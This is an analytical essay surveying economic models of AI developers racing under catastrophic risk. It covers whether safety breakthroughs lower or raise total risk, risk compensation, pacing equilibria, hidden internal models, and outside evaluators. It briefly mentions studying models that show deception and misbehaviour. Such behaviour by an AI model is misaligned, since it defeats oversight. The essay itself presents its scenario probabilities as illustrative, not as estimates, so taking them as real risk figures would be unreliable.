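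The companies' response to a breakthrough can also add to the gain, as it does at the lowest yield in the table. Suppose they start there, with 95% of their computing power in research and a risk of 89%, and a breakthrough raises the yield to the baseline. If they stayed at 95%, the risk would fall to 81%. But a month of delay is now worth more to them, so they slow to 50%, and the risk falls to 75%. Their response adds 6 percentage points to the gain, whereas in the rows above the baseline it takes some away. Whether competition reduces the gain from safety progress may therefore depend on how much the companies can already learn in a month.

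### More computing power for safety

Gan also tries giving safety research a larger share of the computing power, which makes companies do more safety research rather than making each month of it more productive.

When all three companies have to put 10% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research from 50% to 59%, and the risk falls from 75% to 67.5%. At 25%, they put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%. Using five times as much computing power for safety thus lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, even though the companies also do more capability research.

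Part of the shortfall comes from safety research itself. Gan assumes that half of baseline learning would happen without any computing power set aside for it, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share fivefold therefore makes the companies learn only about 1.6 times as fast. If they had kept their research share at 50%, this faster learning would still have brought the risk below 51%, since learning 1.5 times as fast does so in the table. The faster race accounts for the rest.

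The companies can respond in this way because they take the extra computing power from their customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes pairing a 25% safety share with a rule that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so the companies could not race harder to make up for the extra safety work.

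### What the race leaves out

The probabilities in Gan's tables depend on an invented scenario. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk at full speed come from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The safety yield comes from the project's suggestion that strict regulation might lower the risk to about 40%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper with the same model of takeoff, describes its results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

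Gan's model gives customers too little weight. A company in the model cares about the prize and its value at the end of the takeoff period, but not about what customers pay along the way, so it can leave them with nothing when the safety share rises to 25%. A real company that did this would lose the revenue it needs to buy more chips, and might lose the customers as well. The model probably exaggerates how far companies would go, although Gan notes in the companion paper that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

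The companies also cannot choose how much safety research to do. Gan fixes their safety share because, if customers are worth nothing to them, they would otherwise move computing power from customers to safety. The results therefore do not show whether a company would cut its own safety research after someone else's breakthrough, which would take back more of the gain. Each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down when it is well ahead or speed up when a rival gets close.

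Some of the model's assumptions about safety learning may make its results too pessimistic. The companies' computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, but this doesn't speed up safety research, whose progress depends only on its share of that power. If the extra computing power or the more capable AI did help, safety research would progress fastest in the final months, when Gan's companies face most of the danger. Waiting at that stage could then be more valuable than in the model.

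The calculations also fail under some assumptions. At half the baseline yield, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all three companies behave alike. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of contest sensitivity makes the companies settle at a 50% research share. Where Gan did find an equilibrium, numerical checks confirmed that no company would gain by leaving it, but did not prove it was the only one.

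The speed of the race depends heavily on the contest sensitivity, which is how much an early arrival helps a company win. If it is halved, the companies put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 49%. If it is doubled, they put in 95%, and the risk is 81%. Gan chose the value in between so that the companies would put in the assumed 50%, and did not estimate it from how AI customers behave when one company releases a better model a few months before the others.

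## The case that safer technology can raise total risk

In most of the cases so far, competition offset some or all of the gain from a safety breakthrough. Developers could also respond by taking so much more risk that the total danger rises. This can happen when fear of a disaster has kept them from using the most powerful systems they can build, because a better safety technique may reduce that fear enough that they start using those systems while they are still dangerous.

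Few people die on a bridge that looks too rotten to cross. If engineers repair it just enough to tempt people onto it, more may fall, but almost nobody will fall once the repairs are complete. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this kind of risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a possible example. It makes AI more reliable, but in *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests that it may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models, which may also be more dangerous. It is hard to know whether the laboratories would otherwise have held those models back.

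Safety work can also raise risk when a developer has no rivals. In Trammell's central case, a lone laboratory's chance of survival stayed at 37% however much safety work outsiders did. That case assumes the laboratory would lose only its profits in a catastrophe. If its staff think that life without AI is better than a catastrophe caused by AI, *Notes on risk compensation* finds that more safety work lowers the chance of survival.

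As an invented example, suppose the laboratory loses 10 units in a catastrophe and otherwise gains *C* units from a system of capability *C*. The probability of survival is again e^(−C/S), where *S* is the amount of safety work. The laboratory does best by setting *C* equal to *S* − 10, or by building nothing if *S* is below 10.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
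| 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% |

With 8 units of safety work, even a weak system is too dangerous to be worth building, so the laboratory builds nothing and everyone is safe. Above 8 units, each increase in safety work leads the laboratory to accept more danger.

### Two rivals and a half-understood technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study the same problem between two rivals in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft. They write about states racing for a military or political advantage, for example with AI-controlled weapons, but note that technology companies face similar pressures.

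States often have to choose between a more powerful way of using a weapon and a safer one. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for orders, in case they lost contact with Washington. This made an invasion easier to stop, but Eisenhower knew it also made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

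In the model, each rival's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. At level 3, a rival has mastered the technology and can win immediately and safely. Below level 3, it has some chance of moving up a level at the end of each period, set at 25% in the examples that follow.

Each rival sees the other's level, and then both choose at the same time. Either can wait or deploy. A rival at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build (full deployment) or a weaker version that it understands better (cautious deployment). A rival at level 1 can build only the weaker version and doesn't yet understand it well, so any deployment it makes counts as full.

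An attempt can bring victory, cause a disaster for both sides, or fail harmlessly. The table shows the chance of each outcome if full deployment carries a 20% risk of disaster and the other side does not interfere.

| Attempt | Disaster | Victory | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment at level 2 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Cautious deployment at level 2 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Full deployment at level 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

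If both rivals deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If their versions are equally powerful, the order is random. Going first is valuable because a victory ends the race before the other side can win or cause a disaster.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both rivals −1. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a rival finds the other's safe victory than its own. Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1 so both rivals would rather lose than have a disaster. At an enmity of 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster.

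A rival that waits may reach level 3 and win safely, but the other may win first. Each rival's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the same parameter values can produce more than one equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues always use the equilibrium with the lowest total risk, which is the probability that the race ends in disaster at any point. Their results therefore describe rivals who are as careful as the situation allows.

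### How a safety gain backfires

Suppose one rival starts at level 2, the other starts at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of full deployment and hold the risk of cautious deployment at 5%.

When full deployment carries a risk above about 20%, neither rival ever deploys fully. Both wait while one is behind, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy cautiously. When the risk is between about 17% and 20%, they deploy fully only if they are tied at level 2. Until then, the leader deploys cautiously and the laggard waits. When the risk is below about 17%, both deploy fully at every stage.

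The table gives total risk for this pair and for a more hostile pair with an enmity of 0.6. The figures are calculated from the settings that Stafford and colleagues used for their graphs.

| Risk of each full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
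| 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

For the less hostile pair, cutting the risk of full deployment from 40% to 25% changes nothing, because neither rival was using it. A further cut to 16% more than quadruples the total risk, from 3.7%. Cuts beyond that lower the total, but the rivals are still worse off at 5% than they were at 25%. The total returns to 3.7% only when the risk of full deployment falls to about 3.5%, which is lower than the risk of cautious deployment was at the start.

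The upper threshold comes from the choice that tied rivals face. If both deploy cautiously, each has an expected loss of about 0.22, from the chances of disaster and of losing. If one switches to full deployment while the other stays cautious, it goes first and will almost certainly either win or cause a disaster. Its expected loss is then the risk of full deployment plus about 0.01. Switching therefore reduces a rival's expected loss once that risk falls below about 21%, which matches the threshold of roughly 20% that Stafford and colleagues report. The other rival then switches too, because it would otherwise always go second.

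The leader changes its behaviour before any tie occurs. It used to wait, because both developers would be careful even if the laggard caught up. Now a tie would be dangerous, so the leader tries to win before one happens by deploying cautiously. When full deployment carries a 19% risk, these early attempts account for about 7 of the 9.6 percentage points of total risk, even though the leader's version of the technology is no more dangerous than before.

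At the lower threshold, the laggard decides that deploying its own half-understood version is worth the risk. The leader then deploys its most powerful version to act first. Total risk rises from about 9% to 18%, the largest jump.

Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Proposition 1, for rivals who are tied at level 2. If cautious deployment carries a low enough risk and the weaker version succeeds neither too often nor too rarely, there is a threshold for the risk of full deployment. Making full deployment safer has no effect on total risk until its risk falls to that threshold. Total risk then jumps, and any further improvement lowers it. They also checked a wide range of other settings by computer and found the same pattern when one rival starts behind.

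### Why hostile rivals benefit sooner

A safety gain is more likely to help when rivals are more hostile. In the table, a cut from 25% to 16% lowers total risk from 26.7% to 17.1% at an enmity of 0.6, but raises it from 3.7% to 17.1% at an enmity of 0.3.

Hostile rivals already deploy fully when the risk is 25%. Losing is twice as bad for them, so a tied rival expects a payoff of about −0.36 if both are cautious, and it deploys fully at any risk below about 34%. Safety research can't lead these rivals to deploy fully, because they already do. Reckless companies at the performance boundary benefited from safety research for a similar reason in the last section.

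The hostile pair also has a valley, but it starts at a higher level of danger and takes less progress to leave. Total risk is 8.1% when full deployment is too dangerous to use. It returns to 8.1% once the risk of full deployment falls to about 7.6%, compared with 3.5% for the other pair.

Even so, raising enmity never lowers total risk in the model, and at a full-deployment risk of 25% the hostile pair is seven times as likely to suffer a disaster as the friendlier pair. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. By their reasoning, a partial safety advance would do more harm between the friendlier countries, because they start out more cautious and could therefore become more careless.

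Caution may still be keeping fully autonomous weapons out of use. According to Stafford and colleagues, major military powers have avoided fielding them for fear that, without human supervision, they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. Some experts expect such weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Before then, a partial safety improvement might persuade a government to use them while substantial danger remains, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing partial results.

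### How far to trust the thresholds

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the side that causes it, when there are more than two rivals, and when some danger remains even at the highest level of knowledge. The result therefore doesn't depend on the technology becoming perfectly safe, a prospect that gives rivals in the main model an unusually good reason to wait.

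This effect depends on how careful the rivals were to begin with. At a full-deployment risk of 25% and an enmity of 0.3, the same settings support a second equilibrium, in which tied rivals deploy fully because each expects the other to. Total risk is then about 10% instead of 3.7%. If the rivals start there, cutting full-deployment risk to 19% lowers total risk slightly, and the only remaining increase is the jump at 17%. Stafford and colleagues choose the least risky equilibrium, in which rivals start out most cautious and safety research can therefore reduce their caution the most.

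The jumps are also sharper than they would be in practice, because a rival at level 2 has only two versions of the technology to choose from. Real developers can add one capability at a time or give a system to a few customers first, so they would probably give up caution more gradually. Dafoe has since warned in an online discussion that such models can have very complex strategic dynamics and that "one can often generate a counter-intuitive result". This result would be easier to trust if a different kind of model also produced it.

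### When companies stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides such a model. Two companies develop a technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, and the model examines how far they go. A company that stops cannot start again, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out.

A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading company is, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. This risk comes only from developing the technology further, so it disappears once both companies stop, and they go on earning profits from what they have built.

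Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% for the rest of its existence, but with a 2% chance of a disaster that would wipe out all its future profits. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss, so the company carries on. If the chance of disaster were 4%, it would stop. In general, a company stops when the hazard rises to its *proportional return*, the percentage by which a little more development would increase its profits.

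The return may depend on how advanced the rival is, so Fudenberg and Koh give a range for where the leading company stops. The range runs from where it would stop if its rival had never begun developing to where it would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stop. The leading company stops within this range in every equilibrium, as long as each company can see immediately when the other has stopped.

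If profits grow exponentially with development, each further month raises them by the same percentage, however far the rival has got. The range of possible stopping points then shrinks to one.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower hazard never brings either end of the range closer and generally moves both further out. Safer technology therefore tends to lengthen the race. Whether it also raises the probability of disaster depends on how much further the companies go and how dangerous the extra distance is.

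### A worked case

The following calculation applies Fudenberg and Koh's stopping condition to invented numbers. The companies' proportional return is always 1, and the hazard is *kt*, where *t* is the time they have spent developing and *k* is how quickly the hazard grows. Safety researchers lower *k*.

The companies stop when kt = 1, so they stop at t = 1/k. By then the hazard has risen in a straight line from 0 to 1, and its average has been one half. The cumulative hazard is that average multiplied by the time, or 1/(2k), which gives

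probability of disaster = 1 − exp(−1/(2k)).

| Growth of the hazard (k) | Companies stop at | Risk if they still stopped at 1 | Risk where they do stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 12% | 86% |

Halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk from 39% to 22% if the companies stopped where they used to. Instead they go twice as far, and the risk rises to 63%. The hazard at the point where they stop is the same as before, and so is the average hazard along the way, but they are exposed to it for twice as long.

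This result depends heavily on the assumption that profits grow exponentially. If profits instead grow in proportion to development, the percentage gain from a little more development shrinks as a company advances. The company's proportional return is 1/*t*, and it stops developing where 1/*t* = *kt*. The cumulative hazard is then one half whatever the value of *k*, so safety research has no effect on risk, as in Trammell's central case. If profits level off, the return falls faster, and safer technology lowers the risk. The table uses a return of 1/*t*³ as an example.

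| How profits grow | Proportional return | Risk at k = 1 | Risk at k = 0.5 | Risk at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| In proportion to development | 1/t | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Towards a ceiling | 1/t³ | 39% | 30% | 22% |

A young industry's profits may grow by a steady percentage for some years, but they can't do so forever. The important question is whether AI companies' profits would start to level off before the danger made the companies stop.

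The assumption that the hazard grows in a straight line matters less for the direction of the result than for its size. In their own examples, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard grow exponentially. If it starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 1, and the proportional return is still 1, the risk is 55%. Halving the hazard at every stage raises the risk only to 59%, because a hazard that grows this fast soon makes up the difference. Halving its growth rate instead raises the risk to 80%.

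### If the danger outlasts the race

Fudenberg and Koh's main model leaves out state hazard, the danger from systems already in use, but they consider it briefly at the end of their paper. A company then faces the existing hazard whether it stops or not, so it weighs its proportional return only against the extra hazard that further development would add for good. It stops when the return has fallen to

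(growth of the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

Say the hazard is 10% a year and another year of development would add 2 percentage points to it. With a discount rate of 5%, the company stops once its return falls below 0.02/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 13%. If a safety technique removes 5 percentage points of hazard at every stage, the company stops once its return falls below 0.02/(0.05 + 0.05), or 20%. It stops sooner because it expects to survive longer and so has more to lose. Fudenberg and Koh describe the reverse as a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which companies that already face severe danger care less about adding to it.

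A safety technique that halved the hazard at every stage would not have this benefit. It would also halve the hazard's growth, so the company would keep going until its return fell to 0.01/0.10, or 10%. As in the main model, the company would go further than it did without the technique.

### Whether the extra danger is worth it

People who accept more risk usually gain something in return. In the worked example, companies that go twice as far have much better technology if they survive. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much of each company's gain comes at its rival's expense.

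Suppose each company's profits start at 1, and its rival's progress takes away a quarter of the growth that its own progress brings. Multiplying the profits at the stopping point by the chance of surviving to earn them gives 1.28 when *k* is 1 and 1.65 when *k* is 0.5. The companies are better off on average with the safer technology, despite a 63% chance of ruin. If the rival's progress takes away three quarters of the growth, the figures are 0.78 and 0.61. The companies would then have done better never to start the race, and safer technology makes their position worse. (These figures leave out what the companies earn along the way, and any harm to other people.)

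Stafford and colleagues' model does not include such a benefit, since the only prize is beating the other side. When a safety gain raises total risk from 3.7% to 17.1% at an enmity of 0.3, the rivals' average loss rises from 0.18 to 0.30. The model may fairly describe two states seeking military dominance, but it fits less well for companies whose customers would gain from a better product whichever company sold it.

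A large enough safety improvement can also lower total risk even when smaller ones raise it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, rivals become safer again once they are deploying fully at every stage. In the worked case with exponential profits, no improvement short of removing the hazard altogether would help, but only because the companies can keep raising performance forever. If performance cannot exceed 4, the risk peaks at 86% when *k* is 0.25, then falls to 33% when *k* is 0.05 and to 8% when *k* is 0.01. Researchers would still have to make the technology more than 16 times as safe as it was at the start before the risk fell below the original 39%.

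Modeling Cooperation, whose model has three authors in common with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, considers a rise in total risk very unlikely in practice, as the last section described. It still concludes that where companies are fairly careful, "only the largest safety improvements are guaranteed to improve equilibrium safety". Its doubts are about the particular assumptions that produce a rise in its own model. In Stafford and colleagues' model, total risk rises because rivals abandon a cautious version of the technology for a powerful one, so those doubts don't settle whether that result applies.

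Both *Safety Not Guaranteed* and *Racing to Ruin* assume that danger can deter a competitor from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that it does not. In its model, the risk of catastrophe affects every competitor's payoff in the same way and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so even the prospect of a very large catastrophe deters no one. If that is right, making the technology safer cannot tempt competitors to race harder.

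The disagreement is partly about what a company achieves by stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops at the right moment knows its rival will see this and stop too, so stopping ends the danger. If the rival would carry on instead, a company that stopped would lose its place in the race and still face much the same danger.

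## The case that faster safety progress makes restraint possible

A company has more reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. They find that faster safety progress makes this restraint easier to sustain, while a fall in the level of danger makes it harder.

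### A rising safety threshold

Each firm in the model can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change its speed at any moment. Its capability is its total development so far. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for how much capability people can handle. When *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

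Only the more advanced firm creates danger, and only while it is above the threshold. During that time, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. After a pause, the danger lasts until the threshold rises to that firm's level, because the systems that cause it still exist.

A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together. In the examples below, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so two firms at full speed each multiply their profits by about 2.7 in each unit of time. Firms discount future profits at rate *r* and ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took that harm into account.

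*Racing* means developing at full speed whatever happens. Under *pacing*, a firm's speed depends on its position. Tied firms develop at full speed until they reach the threshold, then rise with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind goes at full speed, which doesn't add to the danger as long as it stays behind. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go, if at all, and then waits for its rival to catch up.

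A leader on the threshold that holds its speed to *g* runs no risk, but its rival catches up and the leader loses the extra profits from being ahead. The two firms can then continue together without danger. The leader could instead race to keep its lead, but it would face the danger for as long as the firms survive.

Unless the danger is severe, the leader benefits from waiting only if its rival will also hold back after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the rival never stops racing. If the leader slows until the rival draws level and then races, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the beginning.

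### Two cutoffs

The conditions for restraint are easiest to see if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Call it *λ*.

If two tied firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing raises that rate by (1 − g)(α − β), to α − β, but exposes both firms to the hazard *λ*. A constant hazard lowers the expected value of future profits by exactly as much as an equal cut in their growth rate would. Both firms therefore do better by pacing if *λ* is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

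If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows from 1 to *g* gives up (1 − g)α of growth, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. The leader chooses to slow down only if *λ* is greater than (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival also slows down.

Theorem 1 of the paper uses these cutoffs to describe what the firms can do in equilibrium:

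- **Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms on the threshold cannot pace forever in any equilibrium.
- **Hazard between the cutoffs, or equal to either.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Hazard above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

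### Faster progress and less danger

The table compares two improvements in safety from the same starting point, with a constant hazard.

| Case | Speed of safety progress (g) | Hazard (λ) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Faster safety progress | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing only |
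| Less danger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |

Faster safety progress reduces what a firm gives up by not racing. A firm that paces now develops at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, so racing offers much less extra growth. Racing remains just as dangerous, because the hazard above the threshold is still 0.7. Pacing firms also build more capable systems than before, and do so safely.

Cutting the hazard to 0.3 doesn't change what firms lose by holding back, but it gives them less reason to do so. If they were already racing, the chance of disaster in one unit of time falls from 50% to 26%, but if they were pacing, they start to race and the chance rises from zero to 26%.

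In the low-hazard case, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races from the threshold earns at least as much as it would if both firms raced, because a slower rival only raises its profits. Each firm must earn at least that much under any arrangement that lasts, and it would earn less under permanent pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 2(a) goes further and shows that perpetual racing is then the only possible outcome for tied firms on the threshold, even if they can reward and punish each other for past behaviour. This also requires r + λ to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example the right side is 5, so the discount rate would have to be above 4.7, while most of the paper's illustrations use 3. With less discounting, the firms might find another arrangement, perhaps taking turns in the lead, but they still could not pace permanently.

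In Gan's model, companies respond to faster safety learning by speeding up, which cancels about a third of the gain. Each company must choose one level of research for the whole race, so it can't make its caution depend on a rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can slow down, watch what the rival does and speed up again, so each has a reason to reward the other's restraint.

### When the danger grows with distance

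With a constant hazard, a system just above the threshold is as dangerous as one far above it. If the hazard instead grows as systems move further above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing safer, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. That gives firms less reason to hold back.

Proposition 1 shows that the drop in what developers give up by showing restraint outweighs this second effect if the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate with distance. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a discount rate of 3, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. At a *g* of 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs. Raising *g* to 0.8 halves the effective hazard to about 0.45, but the upper cutoff falls faster, from 1 to 0.4. The effective hazard is then above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

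If the hazard per unit of distance is small, though, no speed of safety progress is enough to sustain pacing. Even when *g* is just below 1, the firms in this example cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is less than twice the distance, and racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard is four times the distance. With safety that close behind, racing firms barely rise above the threshold, so they face little danger.

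The argument can fail if danger accelerates with distance. Suppose the hazard is 14 times the square of the distance, which Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions rule out. At a *g* of 0.5, the effective hazard is about 0.56, above the lower cutoff of 0.5, so both firms prefer pacing to racing. At a *g* of 0.8, it is about 0.17, below the lower cutoff of 0.2, so they prefer racing. In this example, faster safety progress removes the restraint. Danger might well accelerate if each new capability made the others more dangerous, but nobody has measured the hazard well enough to say whether this is true of AI.

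### Starting from the wrong place

Even if pacing is an equilibrium, firms may start too far above the threshold to pace, because waiting there means giving up growth while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.7, a *g* of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, tied firms pause only if the threshold will reach them within about 0.07 units of time. Otherwise, they race forever. When *g* is 0.8, they are willing to wait more than twice as long.

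Whether a leader on the threshold waits for its rival can also depend on the size of its lead. When *g* is 0.5, the leader waits only if the rival can catch up within about 0.2 units of time, because a larger lead is too valuable to give up. When *g* is 0.8, it waits however far behind the rival is.

A single breakthrough that raises the threshold once, without making it rise faster afterward, has a more limited effect. Firms at the old threshold race safely to the new one and then face the same choice as before. But for firms that had gone too far past the old threshold to turn back, the breakthrough could bring the threshold close enough to make a pause worthwhile.

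This narrows the case for faster safety progress. A technique that makes today's systems easier to align may raise the threshold once, or lower the hazard above it. To raise *g*, it would have to permanently speed up safety research relative to the fastest pace at which firms can develop AI. As AI speeds up capability research, safety research has to speed up by the same proportion to keep *g* constant.

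### Where safety progress comes from

In the model, the threshold rises at a speed the firms can't affect, and none of them pays for it. Real AI companies pay for much of their own safety research, and if the results protect everyone, each would prefer that its rival pay for it. The race could then lower *g* as well as respond to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also leaves out how much firms choose to invest in safety, and names this as a natural extension of its model.

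Safety progress may also depend on how capable models are. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the kinds of deception and misbehaviour that researchers needed to study. Studying alignment in them was like doing "experiments on bacteria" to understand human psychology. Amodei thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

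If that is right, a pause is more likely to help now than it was then. But the threshold might rise more slowly again once researchers had learned what they could from the current generation of AI systems. Waiting is attractive in the model because the threshold rises steadily. Without that steady rise, pacing firms would have to choose between waiting for ever smaller gains in safety and building a stronger system to learn from.

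### More than two firms

Berkowitz counted four big companies among those that endorsed a slower pace in September, but the model includes only two. If the leader waits for its closest rival, a third company may pass them both. If that company goes above the threshold, everyone faces the danger, including the two that held back.

In a different model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources across more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk that artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, leads to doom. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative.

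That model also offers some support for restraint. UChicago News reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down in response. They would do so even without the threat of a future race, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms need. The difficulty is making the commitment convincing.

### Moving from racing to pacing

Between the cutoffs, firms may race even though they would all be better off pacing. At the starting point in the table, neither firm can solve this by slowing down alone, because its rival may take the lead. Faster safety progress that leaves them between the cutoffs makes restraint more attractive but doesn't ensure it, because the firms also need to expect restraint from each other.

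One strategy that sustains such expectations is a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 shows that this works for a wide range of profit functions if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every point along the way and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The limit on the hazard keeps the threat believable, because if the hazard were greater, a firm might not want to race even after its rival had cheated.

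Cooperation need not make development safer, either, because firms that learned to trust each other could use that trust to share the profits of a dangerous race. Proposition 2 shows that with a constant hazard between the cutoffs, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns at full speed than by pacing. In the example, this requires a discount rate below 1.3. The first turn immediately puts one firm above the threshold.

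Public statements may help companies expect restraint from one another. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. It describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

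But coordination carries legal risks. Within days of the September endorsements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In the model, firms can pace without signing anything, because each is better off pacing if it expects the other to. Real companies would probably have to discuss what counts as pacing, and a court might treat those discussions as a conspiracy.

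### Hidden models

So far, each firm could always see its rival's capability. In practice, AI companies use models internally for some time before release, so a company could break its word long before anyone else noticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a *deployment lag*, *L*, between building a model and releasing it. Until release, rivals can't see the model, and it earns no profits and creates no danger.

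During the lag *L*, a cheating firm develops at full speed while its rival develops at *g*. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close if both then race. A longer lag produces a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

Proposition 4 shows that pacing is impossible at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and possible at every lag if it reaches the upper one. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and stays below the upper one at every distance, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. The table gives that maximum for a constant hazard, with a *g* of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3.

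| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

For restraint to hold, firms need to see each other's progress sooner as the danger falls. Faster safety progress allows a longer lag before they see it. At a hazard of 0.7, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the longest lag that allows restraint from 0.20 to 0.55, and at 0.8 restraint is possible at any lag. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, however great the danger. A firm that expects its rival to be racing in secret gains nothing by holding back, because the rival will determine the danger anyway. *Racing to Ruin* also finds that slow monitoring can make endless racing self-enforcing.

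The lag is substantial in practice. In December 2026, Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the November model was well ahead of the company's best public one. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public products would have been at least three months out of date.

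Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

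Evaluator access shortens the lag before rivals see a developer's progress only if they learn something from the evaluation. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals. The model of competing developers has no such conflict between informing rivals and helping them, because a firm that sees its rival's progress learns how far the rival has got but not how it got there.

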